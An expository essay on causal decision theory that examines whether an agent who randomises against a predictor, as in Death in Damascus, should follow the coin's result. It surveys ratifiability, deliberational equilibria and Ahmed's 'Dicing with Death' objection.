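# Carrying out a randomised choice after its result is known: causal decision theory and dynamic consistency

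## The question and the ideas it needs

Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent should choose whichever option she expects to have the best effects, and should give no weight to what her choice merely indicates about things she cannot influence. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to puzzles in which somebody has predicted what the agent will do. In some of these puzzles, every definite choice looks mistaken as soon as the agent has made it, and several writers have proposed that she should choose at random instead, for example by tossing a coin. But once she sees how the coin landed, she knows what she is about to do, and she may then have grounds for doing something else.

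The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) reprints their telling and traces the story back through a Somerset Maugham play to versions at least as old as the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper added an appointment book, which Death filled in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

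In a simplified version of the case, a traveller must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus. Death waits in the city where he predicted she would be, and nothing she does now can change where he waits. She values surviving at 1 and dying at 0.

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide where to go, with heads for Aleppo and tails for Damascus. Death could foresee that she would toss the coin but not how it would land. She sees that it has landed heads. Should she go to Aleppo?

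### Effects and evidence

Decision theorists score an option by its expected utility, an average of the values of its possible outcomes in which likelier outcomes count for more. Causal decision theorists compute the average over states, meaning ways the world might be that the agent's choice cannot influence. Write P(K) for her credence, or degree of belief, that state K obtains, and v(A, K) for the value to her of doing A in K. The causal expected utility of A is then

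U(A) = Σ P(K) × v(A, K),

with the sum running over all the states K. The credences are the ones she has now, and they are the same for every option she considers.

Evidential decision theorists use a different weight. They score A by how good the news would be that she had chosen it:

E(A) = Σ P(K | A) × v(A, K),

where P(K | A) is her credence in K on the assumption that she does A.

The two formulas rank the options differently in Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* uses a compact version. A game-show contestant may take one of two boxes, L (for "less") or M (for "more"). If the producers predicted L, they put $100 in L and $110 in M. If they predicted M, they left L empty and put $10 in M. Their predictions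 are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever box the contestant takes.

On the evidential formula, L is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 and M is worth 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, so an evidential decision theorist takes L. For the causal calculation, let p be the contestant's present credence that the producers predicted L. Then U(L) = 100p, while U(M) = 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10. M is worth ten dollars more for every value of p, because it holds ten dollars more than L whatever the producers predicted.

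Gallow argues for the causal side with a story about advice. The contestant is playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see into the boxes and will beg for M whatever he sees. An evidential decision theorist who shares his aim completely will still take L. She would even give up $60 of his money to stop him describing the contents. She knows the description would lead her to take M, which she now values at 20, whereas L less the $60 is worth 30.

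Defenders of the other answer point out that people who take L usually go home richer. Causal decision theorists reply that those people had better boxes in front of them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares people who take L with business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, though flying business class didn't make them rich. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem for more than fifty years. The question about the coin does not depend on who is right, because it concerns what a causal decision theorist should do by her own standards.

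### Why neither city is a stable choice

Return to the traveller before anyone offers her a coin. Let a be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. If Death predicts perfectly, a is also her credence that Death is waiting in Aleppo. So

U(Aleppo) = 1 − a and U(Damascus) = a.

Suppose she starts out inclined to stay in Damascus, with a = 0.2. Aleppo is then worth 0.8 and Damascus 0.2, so she decides to leave. But deciding to leave raises a. Once she is 90 per cent sure of going, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9. Each city looks worse to her the surer she becomes that she will be in it.

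This does not require perfect prediction. If Death is right only nine times in ten, Aleppo is worth 0.9 − 0.8a and Damascus 0.1 + 0.8a, so a traveller who is certain of going to Aleppo (a = 1) still values staying in Damascus nine times as much.

Armendt argues that the traveller should not just do the sum once and act on the answer, because a rational choice should rest on everything relevant that the agent believes when she makes it. By the time the traveller is ready to leave, she has a new belief about where Death is. The contestant in Newcomb's problem also learns about her situation by deliberating. As she settles on M, she grows confident that L is empty. That is disappointing, but M is still ten dollars ahead, so she has no reason to reconsider. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, calls this sort of news informational feedback. The traveller's feedback causes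 trouble because it bears on which option is better.

The pull in both directions stops only at a = ½, where the two cities are worth ½ each. This is a deliberative equilibrium, a set of credences about one's own act that further deliberation gives no reason to change.

The test that each city fails has a name, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An option is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once the agent is sure she will take it. To state this exactly, let U_X(Y) be the causal expected utility of Y as the agent would calculate it after becoming certain that she will do X:

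U_X(Y) = Σ P(K | X) × v(Y, K).

An option X is ratifiable if U_X(X) is at least U_X(Y) for every available option Y. A traveller certain of Aleppo values Aleppo at 0 and Damascus at 1, so Aleppo is not ratifiable, and by symmetry neither is Damascus. A contestant certain of taking M values M at 20 and L at 10, so M is ratifiable. A contestant certain of taking L values L at 90 and M at 100, so L is not ratifiable.

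Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. Gibbard and Harper thought the instability was a peculiarity of such cases, not a fault in the theory. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, held that an unratifiable act can be rational. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, holds that nobody can rationally choose an unratifiable option. On his view, if no option is ratifiable, the agent must remain undecided, and something other than a choice will settle what she does. Gallow sees the shifting verdicts as a reason to revise the theory.

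### Choosing at random

Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus are pure options, acts the traveller can choose outright. A randomised choice is a decision to let a chance process with set probabilities select among pure options. Its result is the pure option that the process selects. A randomised choice is often called a "mixed strategy", "mixed act" or "mixed decision" in the literature.

An agent randomises when she chooses to be less certain of her own act than she could have been, so merely being unsure is not enough. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives the example of Julie, who has not randomised but does not know what she will order for lunch tomorrow because she has not yet thought about it. The traveller at a = ½ may likewise be merely stuck, and philosophers differ over how a causal decision theorist gets from being stuck to tossing a coin. Zollman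 also requires that the randomising process be uncorrelated with the state of the world, which rules out a coin that always lands on the city without Death in it.

In everyday decisions, an agent gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between two options. The value of tossing is the average of the two options' values, so it cannot exceed the value of the better option. A rational agent will therefore toss only when the options are equally valuable, and then she has nothing to regret however the coin lands.

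The causal formula never scores the traveller's coin above the better of the two cities. Let q be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. The coin is worth ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½, whatever q is, and the better city is always worth at least ½. The coin looks better when an even chance of living is compared with certain death because that comparison is between someone sure to toss and someone sure to choose a city outright, who have different beliefs about where Death is.

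Tossing the coin is at least ratifiable if Death, when he foresees a toss, is equally likely to wait in either city. A traveller certain that she will toss then has q = ½, so the coin, Aleppo and Damascus are all worth ½ to her and no alternative looks better. Armendt credits this answer to Harper but warns against solving a problem by adding options to it. Some versions of the story rule the answer out by having Death hunt down anyone who randomises. Tossing the coin also doesn't help the traveller escape if Death can foresee how it will land.

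### Before the toss, before the look and after it

An agent can appraise a randomised choice at three different moments, and arguments about whether the choice is "stable" often leave open which one is meant.

Before the toss, the traveller compares the randomised choice as a whole with choosing either city outright. The calculation just given and the verdict that the coin is ratifiable both apply at this point.

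In the next interval, the coin has landed but she has not looked at it. The result is now a fact, but her evidence has not changed. Her credence that she will go to Aleppo is still ½, so every option has the same value as before. An agent can even reach her destination without leaving this interval. If a driver tosses the coin out of her sight and takes her to the chosen city in a closed carriage, she arrives without ever having had to decide whether to obey the result.

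She then looks at the coin and gains self-information, which is anything an agent learns about herself, such as which act she is about to perform. Strictly, she learns only how the coin landed, and heads is evidence that she will go to Aleppo only to the extent that she expects to do as the coin directs. If she is certain that she will follow it, her credence that she will go to Aleppo rises from ½ to 1. A traveller who meant to do the opposite would learn from heads that she was about to stay in Damascus, and one who thought she was as likely to defy the coin as to follow it would learn nothing about her act.

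How much this matters depends on what Death could foresee. If he foresaw the toss and her willingness to abide by it, but not that the coin would land heads, her new confidence that she will go to Aleppo is no evidence about where he is. Her credence q stays at ½ and the cities remain tied. If he instead foresaw where she would end up, q rises with her confidence, the value of going to Aleppo falls to 0 and that of going to Damascus rises to 1. She is then back in the predicament the coin was meant to free her from. Zollman remarks that in this situation he "would reach for yet another coin". Plommer makes the same complaint about a contestant who randomises between boxes. She may be content with the randomised choice until she finds herself taking a particular box, and then she expects the money to be in the other one.

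The traveller faces the question of whether to follow the coin's result only if she can still choose after seeing it. Her problem is then connected to dynamic consistency, which is agreement between the plan an agent may rationally adopt at the start and the acts she may rationally perform when their time comes. A plan specifies one act for each point of choice. In a companion post on *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz speaks of a planning perspective and an implementation perspective that one would expect to agree. The plan "Toss the coin, then follow the result" looks reasonable from the planning perspective, but the traveller cannot carry it all out at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view applies the rule of maximising expected utility only to options that an agent can adopt immediately and at will, and counts a sequence of choices as rational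 if each choice in it is rational. On that view, having adopted the plan does not by itself make it rational to leave for Aleppo, and the traveller must assess that choice afresh when it is time to go.

Changing one's mind after learning something new need not be inconsistent. Someone who planned a picnic and wakes to rain is not irrational to stay in. In the comments under Schwarz's post, Gallow and Schwarz discussed whether the result of the coin toss counts as new information in the same way. Gallow had assumed that learning about one's own choices as one makes them does not count, since an agent expects to learn them. Schwarz answered that a coin is different because the agent could not have foreseen how it would land, and so could not have foreseen what she would later do. He granted that it is odd for this information to make such a difference.

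### Abandoning the result and following it

"Should she go where the coin sends her?" combines the questions of whether the traveller, having seen heads, has a reason to abandon Aleppo and whether she has any positive reason to go there. If she has no reason to abandon Aleppo, it does not follow that she has a positive reason to go.

In the case where Death could not foresee the heads, Aleppo and Damascus are worth ½ each to the agent after she looks. She therefore has no reason to abandon the result, but also no reason to follow it, since staying in Damascus would do just as well. Zollman finds the same lack of a reason in game theory, where a player who knows that everyone else is playing their part of a randomised equilibrium has, in his words, "no affirmative reason" to play hers.

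The tie also arises when the coin is biased and the story is not symmetrical. Suppose the camel to Aleppo costs the traveller 0.1, and Death foresees the odds she uses and waits in Aleppo with the same probability she gives to going there. If she gives Aleppo probability a, going there is worth 1 − a − 0.1 and staying is worth a. The fair coin is no longer ratifiable, because at a = ½ going is worth 0.4 and staying is worth 0.5. The ratifiable odds are those at which the two are equal, a = 0.45. In general, where the value of a randomised choice is the average of the values of its possible results, it can match the best alternative only if each of those results does, so the ratifiable odds are those that leave her indifferent between the results.

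An indifferent agent may pick either option, but the coin protected the traveller only on the assumption that she would follow it. Suppose she is the kind of person who tosses, sees heads, notices the tie and stays in Damascus to avoid packing. A Death who can predict her choices will have foreseen that she stays in Damascus whichever way the coin falls, and he will be waiting for her there. So before the toss she needs to be able to expect that she will do as the coin directs, but after it the causal formula gives her no reason to. Some philosophers would appeal here to resolute choice, the policy of carrying out a plan because one adopted it, even when a fresh calculation favours something else. Against the Death who foresaw her destination, resolution would have to override a preference for Damascus rather than just break a tie, because a traveller who has seen heads and is sure she will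 obey values Damascus at 1 and Aleppo at 0.

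## How a causal decision theorist comes to randomise

The causal formula gives the traveller no reason to toss the coin or to follow its result once she has seen it. Anyone who thinks a causal decision theorist should randomise needs a reason other than higher expected utility.

### Why randomising never comes out ahead

Let M be the choice to let a device select option A₁ with probability p₁, option A₂ with probability p₂, and so on. If the device is independent of the state K, then

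U(M) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_i p_i × v(A_i, K) = Σ_i p_i × U(A_i),

and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

An agent who finds two options equally good will therefore be indifferent between all the odds she could set. Zollman points out that tossing a coin increases the number of options she has to choose between, from two equally good ones to infinitely many. She also should not pay for the toss, since in the ordinary theory it is never worth paying to know less about one's own act.

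Game theorists encounter the same indifference. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each lay down a coin. Ann wins both coins if the faces match, and Bob wins both if they differ. Whatever they lay down, one of them would rather have shown the other face, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. It has an equilibrium in which each plays heads with probability ½. But if Bob plays heads half the time, heads, tails and every mixture of them have an expected value of 0 for Ann. Bob is likewise indifferent if Ann plays heads half the time.

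Ann's even odds do guarantee her an expected payoff of 0 even if Bob has worked out her strategy, whereas she would lose every round if she always played heads and Bob noticed. Zollman observes that this guarantee does not matter to an agent who simply maximises expected utility, but it does suggest that a coin is useful for making her hard to predict. The traveller wants Death to be uncertain about her destination, but she has no wish to be uncertain herself and would happily go to Aleppo for sure if Death could not foresee it. The causal formula assigns no value to being hard to predict, because Death has already made his prediction when she chooses.

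### Harper's rule

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, changes the rule of choice so that the agent considers only ratifiable options and takes the one with the highest causal expected utility. Committing to an unratifiable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment is a mistake, and Harper thinks no healthy application of the theory can lead to such a commitment.

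If the traveller could choose only between the two cities, Harper's rule would permit neither, so he lets her randomise. He assumes that Death can foresee the odds she uses but not the result. He treats the story as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with death worth −100 to her and escape worth 0. A fair coin gives her an expected value of −50 whatever Death does. If she stays in Damascus with a probability x greater than ½, Death waits there and her expected value falls to −100x.

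A game devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows how much allowing randomised choices can matter. A very good predictor has hidden money under three shells, and the agent may take one shell.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take shell 2 | 0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | 0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure option, so an agent limited to ratifiable pure options would get ten cents. Suppose instead that she takes shell 2 with probability ⅔ and shell 3 with probability ⅓, and that she assigns the same probabilities to their having been predicted. Shell 2 is then worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 200 = $73.33 and shell 3 is worth ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 20 = $73.33, while shell 1 is worth nothing. The randomised choice is ratifiable and worth far more than ten cents.

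Harper replies in a similar way to Reed Richter, who had argued that causal decision theorists mishandle a game with a partner. The agent and her partner each choose option 1 or option 2, and she expects him to choose as she does. She gets 10 if both choose 1, 100 if they differ, and −1,000 if both choose 2. Richter held that she should obviously play safe with option 1. But an agent certain of choosing 1 expects her partner to choose 1 too, and then she would gain by switching, so option 1 is not ratifiable. Harper recommends choosing 1 with probability 0.9244. If the partner uses the same odds on a separate device, this is worth 16.8 to her, more than the 10 she could expect from option 1. But if his device always agreed with hers, the same odds would be worth about −66.

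Harper's rule excludes the cities before the traveller compares expected utilities, so she tosses the coin even if doing so has no higher expected utility than choosing a city.

### Deliberation that comes to rest

Skyrms reached the same odds by modelling how an agent thinks. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the model as a feedback loop, like the traveller's wavering between the two cities. The agent keeps adjusting her credences about her own act until the loop gives her no new information.

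Harper records one of Skyrms's rules for taking a step. Let a_i be the agent's present credence that she will do A_i. Her present state of mind has a value S, the average of her options' expected utilities weighted by those credences. Let c_i be the amount by which A_i exceeds S, or 0 if it does not. Her new credence in A_i is

(k × a_i + c_i) / (k + Σ_j c_j),

where k measures her caution, so that a larger k means smaller steps. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, works with a continuous version, in which the credence in one of two acts changes at a rate proportional to the difference between their expected utilities.

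Plommer illustrates the rule with a game. A contestant must open box A or box B. The host, an excellent predictor, has put $100 in whichever box he predicted she would leave closed. If she opens A, she also receives a $10 bonus, whatever is inside.

| | $100 is in A | $100 is in B |
|---|---|---|
| Open A | 110 | 10 |
| Open B | 0 | 100 |

Let a be her credence that she will open A. Her credence that the money is in A is then 1 − a, so

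U(A) = 100(1 − a) + 10 = 110 − 100a and U(B) = 100a.

Suppose her credence in opening A, a, starts at ½. A is worth $60, B is worth $50 and her present state is worth $55, so A has an advantage of $5 over her present state. With k = 100, her credence rises to (50 + 5)/105, or about 0.524. A is then worth $57.60 and B $52.40, and her credence rises again, to 0.535 and then to 0.542. The steps shrink as the two values approach each other. The values are equal when 110 − 100a = 100a, which gives a = 11/20, and each box is then worth $55. If her credence goes above 11/20, B becomes the better box and her credence in opening A falls back.

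Plommer turns this resting point into a randomised choice by specifying how the host responds to contestants who randomise. The host foresees the odds a contestant will use but not which box she will open. If she gives A a probability above 11/20, he puts the money in B, and if she gives it less, he puts the money in A. At exactly 11/20 he randomises too, putting the money in A with probability 9/20. A contestant certain that she will use odds of 11/20 then values every option at $55, so her choice is ratifiable, and no other choice is. Plommer values the same randomised choice at much less than $55 if the host foresees which box she will open.

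The odds at which deliberation comes to rest need not be the odds with the best guarantee. In this game a fair coin guarantees an expected $55 wherever the money is, whereas odds of 11/20 yield an expected $60.50 if it is in A and $50.50 if it is in B. Harper treats the two kinds of odds as the same when he adds 5 to the value of staying in Damascus, to reflect a chance to visit one's mother, and says that deliberation still stops at ½. A fair coin does give the best guarantee in that version, but if Death is sure to be wherever the traveller goes, her credence in staying comes to rest at 0.525. So an agent who randomises for safety can set her device differently from one who randomises because her deliberation has stalled.

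### Reasons for stopping there

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, defends the resting point with the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her own decision. He names the maxim after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. In his example, taken from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Johnny values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100 and leaving the button alone at 0. He is 99 per cent sure that he is not a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9 to him. But he thinks that he is 90 per cent likely to be one if he presses, and certainly not one if he does not. Pressing is therefore worth −89 once he is sure he will press, and 10 once he is sure he will not. He can foresee that he will regret either decision as soon as he has made it.

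Arntzenius has Johnny change his credences gradually instead, raising them only for acts that are better than his present state. He stops when pressing and not pressing are both worth 0, which happens when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 0.10. (Some of the corresponding figures in the article contain small errors.) At that point he has no reason to wish he had concluded otherwise. Arntzenius calls the view deliberational decision theory and presents most of it as an exposition of Skyrms.

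James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, endorses the same resting credences, although he does not think that foreseeable regret makes a choice irrational. As Plommer reports it, his argument is that the agent's beliefs should be coherent. If Johnny gives some credence to pressing while ranking it below not pressing, he partly expects to do something he thinks inferior, yet he also believes that he maximises expected utility. Where no option is ratifiable, he can remove this conflict only by coming to value the two acts equally. The information that would lead him to do so is freely available, so he should use it before he acts.

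Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a related argument. A mean demon predicts which of two acts an agent will perform and attaches a loss to that act, 50 for the first or 100 for the second. An agent who knew that she would maximise expected utility, and knew how she would break any tie, would know that she was going to perform a ratifiable act. This game has no ratifiable act, so she cannot know both things. If she does not know how she will break ties, she can consistently expect to maximise expected utility, but only if she is uncertain which act she will perform, with credences of ⅔ in the first and ⅓ in the second, which give both acts an expected utility of −33.3.

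Joyce's and Skyrms's arguments concern the agent's credences and leave open what she should do once she has them. Neither argument implies that she must randomise.

### A device or a state of indecision

The contestant's credence that she will open box A has settled at 11/20. This can be read as an act, in which she hands the choice to a device that selects A with probability 11/20. It can also be read as a state of indecision, in which she has run out of reasons and something other than a reason will determine which box she opens.

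Harper tries to derive the randomised act from the agent's indecision. He writes that a person stuck at the resting point has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If circumstances force this person to act, or if he acts on a whim, he will open each box with a chance equal to his credence that he will open it, without using a coin. This requires his credences to match real chances in his own behaviour. Harper gets this match by supposing that the agent's reasoning is effective in forming his intentions, which is a strong assumption about anyone's psychology.

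Arntzenius is wary of explaining mixed decisions by appeal to randomising devices. Hardly anyone has an adjustable randomiser in their brain, and someone who did would face a different decision problem, with an extra option for each setting. He therefore tentatively proposes that making a mixed decision is just finishing deliberation with certain credences. He admits it is odd that we would then use decision theory to evaluate those credences and no longer to judge which acts are rational.

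Khan reads Skyrms and Huttegger as offering the agent only pure options, so that she is undecided whenever deliberation stops short of certainty. Joyce would allow her to use a chance device if she has one, but would not require it. On his view she may pick either box or any mixture of the two, since all are equally good by her final credences. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, stresses that picking in this way expresses no reason for the act picked. Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, adds that some mechanism outside deliberation must break the tie, and that it will look random to the agent, with the probabilities at which her deliberation settled.

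Zollman would count an agent who finishes deliberating while still uncertain of her act as having adopted a mixed strategy, just like one who tosses a coin. The difference between the two is unimportant for many purposes, but it matters a great deal when we ask whether to carry out a randomised choice. If the contestant uses a device, she can ask whether to comply after it selects a box and before she opens that box. If she is merely undecided, she settles on box A only by reaching for it. She may still pull back, but she would then be abandoning an act she had begun, with no earlier instruction to obey or disobey.

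Deliberation of Skyrms's kind thus leaves the contestant undecided, and she needs a further premise to move from indecision to using a randomising device. Harper's rule requires her to use one whenever a randomised choice is the only ratifiable option. Joyce offers a weaker premise. He suggests that a device set to the odds at which her deliberation settles is an especially salient way of picking between options she values equally. On his view she may use the device, but she does nothing wrong if she just opens a box.

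### When randomising costs something

A randomised choice can at best tie with a pure option, so any charge for randomising makes it worse than a pure option. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) credits Richter with showing in 1984 that such a cost can leave an agent with no ratifiable option. Suppose that Plommer's contestant must pay $1 to use the device. If she is certain that she will use it at odds of 11/20, using it is worth $54 to her, while opening either box directly would be worth $55. The device is then no longer ratifiable, and since neither box was ratifiable before the charge, she has no ratifiable option.

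Halpern proves that a ratifiable option always exists if two conditions hold. Randomising must be free, in the sense that its outcome in each state is just the corresponding mixture of the pure options' outcomes. And the decision to randomise must not be special evidence about the state, so that

P(K | M) = Σ_i p_i × P(K | A_i).

The proof that a ratifiable choice exists resembles Nash's proof that games have equilibria. It assigns to each randomised choice x the set of all choices that would look best to someone certain of choosing x. A choice is ratifiable if it belongs to its own set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one choice does.

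Halpern uses an example to show why the condition about evidence matters. A predictor hides $1,000 in either a red or a blue box. If he predicts that the agent will randomise, he uses the red box. Otherwise, he uses the box he predicts she will leave. If she is certain that she will randomise, she wants to take the red box outright. If she is certain that she will take a particular box, she wants the other one. So none of her options is ratifiable, even though randomising is free.

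Harper calls cases without a ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theorists to have no advice about them. Halpern replies that a penalty for randomising is nothing strange, since people find it mentally taxing to behave randomly. He seems right, and it is awkward that Harper's rule gives the contestant exact odds when the device is free but no advice when it costs a cent. Skyrms had already warned that we cannot assume that a ratifiable option exists, because randomising may carry a penalty or the demon may be able to foresee its outcome. He thought an agent who recognises that she has no ratifiable option might as well choose whatever is best by her present credences and accept the regret, and Halpern agrees.

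### "Dicing with Death"

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used the cost of randomising to argue against causal decision theory in "Dicing with Death" (2014). In Lu's account of the case, the traveller meets a merchant in Damascus who offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin and tell her where to go. Death has foreseen whether she will accept but cannot foresee how the coin will land.

Let f be the fee and d her credence that Death is in Aleppo, with survival worth 1. Then

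U(Aleppo) = 1 − d, U(Damascus) = d and U(coin) = ½ − f.

The better city is still worth at least ½, so the coin, which is worth ½ minus its fee, is never the best option. Yet travellers who pay the merchant survive half the time, while those who choose a city themselves almost always die. An evidential decision theorist values each city at about 0, so she would pay nearly half the value of her life for the coin. Ahmed thinks paying the small fee is the only rational choice, and concludes that causal decision theory is false because it does not recommend paying.

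Causal decision theorists can answer that their theory recommends neither city, since neither is a stable choice. The traveller's credences about what she will do can settle only when all the acts to which she gives any credence are equally valuable. Tossing the coin can never be among the most valuable acts, so her credences settle only when she divides them equally between the cities and gives none to the coin. Whether she lives then depends on whether Death can foresee how her indecision will end. Schwarz compares how travellers of the two schools would fare on average.

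| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the end of indecision | ½ | ½ − f |
| The coin only | ½ | 0 |
| The end of indecision only | 0 | ½ − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal decision theorist does better in the first two rows, where she gets for free the randomness that the merchant sells. She could even toss her own penny, so Lu asks why anyone would pay for randomness they can produce themselves. Ahmed's objection therefore depends on the third row, where Death can predict how the causal decision theorist will break a tie but not how the merchant's coin will land.

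Lu doubts that Death could have this combination of powers. Death cannot extrapolate from the traveller's past, because she has never been in such a predicament before. If he simulates her reasoning, the simulation will end in the same indecision. This reply is not very strong. Something in her brain breaks the tie, and Death might detect it even if she cannot, since he could simulate her brain as well as her reasoning.

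Lu also tries to explain away the intuition that she should pay, using two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of his kick but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment. The gadget would spoil his prediction, so the kicker should obviously use it. In the second, the goalkeeper chooses his side as the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, so using the gadget does not affect where he dives. Lu suggests that people who would pay the merchant are imagining the watchful goalkeeper, whereas Death, who wrote his appointment long ago, is like the one with closed eyes. This is a plausible account of how the intuition might arise, but it will not persuade an evidential decision theorist, who would use the gadget against both goalkeepers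 for the same reason that she takes box L in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz accepts that the third row is possible but questions whether a causal decision theorist would settle there. The calculation that led to indecision assumed that being undecided is worth the average of the two cities. But if Death can foresee how her indecision will end, an undecided traveller is certain to die, so being undecided is worth 0. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing the coin then all look better to her, so she cannot remain undecided. Nor can she settle on tossing the coin, because once she is sure she will toss it, going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without the fee. She therefore has no stable choice, which is the position Richter described.

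Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. In his example, the merchant wants the traveller's arms in exchange for the coin. An evidential decision theorist may still think the coin worth having. But a traveller who is confident that she will buy it can see that walking to Aleppo instead would give her the same even chance of living and let her keep her arms. Perhaps people feel that buying the coin must be rational only because they assume that some option must be, and going straight to either city plainly is not.

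He leaves open what a causal decision theorist should say when no state is stable. She might agree with Harper that decision theory gives no recommendation. Or she might add a rule that ranks unstable states by what the traveller can expect while in them. Being settled on either city, or undecided between them, is then worth 0, and being settled on the coin is worth ½ − f. Under that rule the traveller pays the merchant, although the causal formula never ranks the coin above both cities during her deliberation.

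## What the result tells the agent

Suppose the traveller tosses a coin, from the merchant or her own purse, and sees that it has landed heads, which selects Aleppo. What she should now believe about where Death is depends on how much he could foresee.

### Two kinds of predictor

Plommer distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A choice-foreseeing predictor foresees that the agent will randomise, and with what probabilities, but not the result. A result-foreseeing predictor foresees the act that the chance process will select. Harper and Ahmed both treated Death as a choice-foreseeing predictor, at least about the coin.

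A poker player who bluffs at random is safe from an opponent who can only reconstruct her reasoning, because that reasoning ends in a decision to randomise. But as Zollman points out, randomising doesn't help her if she has a "tell", a mannerism that shows whether she is bluffing.

Plommer argues that the Death of the original story must be result-foreseeing, because the story is about a man who cannot cheat Death, and he could cheat a choice-foreseeing Death half the time by tossing a coin. Gibbard and Harper's description of the appointment book, quoted in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), gives this reading some support, since the book states "in what city he will be" and not the odds of his being there. But the book could still be wrong about people who toss coins. Gibbard and Harper asked only for highly reliable predictions, and Death could have an excellent record if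 hardly anyone randomised. Wallace (2010), in *Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games*, recommends choosing at random against a Death who predicts very well, but is less sure what to say if Death's powers amount to "actual prophecy". The story does not seem to settle which kind of Death it describes, and the two versions are different decision problems.

### When the result favours switching

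Let r be the traveller's credence, once she has seen the result, that Death is in the city the coin selected. Assume for now that Death may have foreseen how the coin would land but had no insight into what she would do afterwards. With survival worth 1,

U(follow) = 1 − r and U(switch) = r,

so she gains 2r − 1 by switching.

If a Death who foresees the agent's choice is equally likely to be in either city, she learns nothing from the result about where he is. So r = ½, and she gains nothing by switching.

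Now suppose Death foresees the coin correctly eight times in ten, whichever way it lands. Before she looks, her credence that he is in Aleppo is ½, because ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = ½. After she sees heads it is

(½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.8.

Following the coin is then worth 0.2 and switching is worth 0.8, a gain of 0.6. Tails would have given her an equally strong reason to go to Aleppo. So she can work out before the toss that she will want to switch, but not to which city.

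The gain of 0.6 can be read as the probability that Death foresaw how the coin would land. Suppose he has a true vision of the coin with probability s, and otherwise picks a city at random. Then r = s + ½(1 − s), so 2r − 1 = s. Switching saves the traveller's life if he had the vision and makes no difference to her chances if he guessed, so her gain from switching is s.

Switching may also cost her something. Perhaps she has already paid for the camel. If the cost is c, switching is worth r − c, and she prefers it to following the coin only if

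r − c > 1 − r, that is, 2r − 1 > c.

She is indifferent when 2r − 1 = c, or r = (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.1, she stays on the road to Aleppo as long as r is no more than 0.55. If r is 0.8, she stays only if c is at least 0.6, a loss as bad for her as a rise of 60 percentage points in her risk of death.

The value of r can exceed ½ even if Death does not foresee the coin. Suppose a choice-foreseeing Death waits in Aleppo six times in ten, however the agent chooses. After heads, r is 0.6 and she gains 0.2 by switching, but she already had that reason to stay in Damascus before the toss. After tails, r is 0.4 and she should do as the coin directs. Against the Death who foresees the coin, she had no reason to favour either city until she saw the result.

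### When Death foresees what she does next

The calculation changes if Death can also foresee what the traveller will do after seeing the coin. Zollman says he would want another coin in this situation, but he does not work through the calculation, which is short.

Let f be her credence, after seeing the result, that she will obey it. If Death foresees perfectly where she will end up, he is in the coin's city if she obeys and in the other city if she does not. Her credence that he is in the coin's city is therefore f, and

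U(obey) = 1 − f and U(disobey) = f.

These are the formulas for going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus in the problem without a coin, with f in place of a. Her deliberation again settles only at f = ½, so she is as undecided as before, and the coin has only changed how her options are described.

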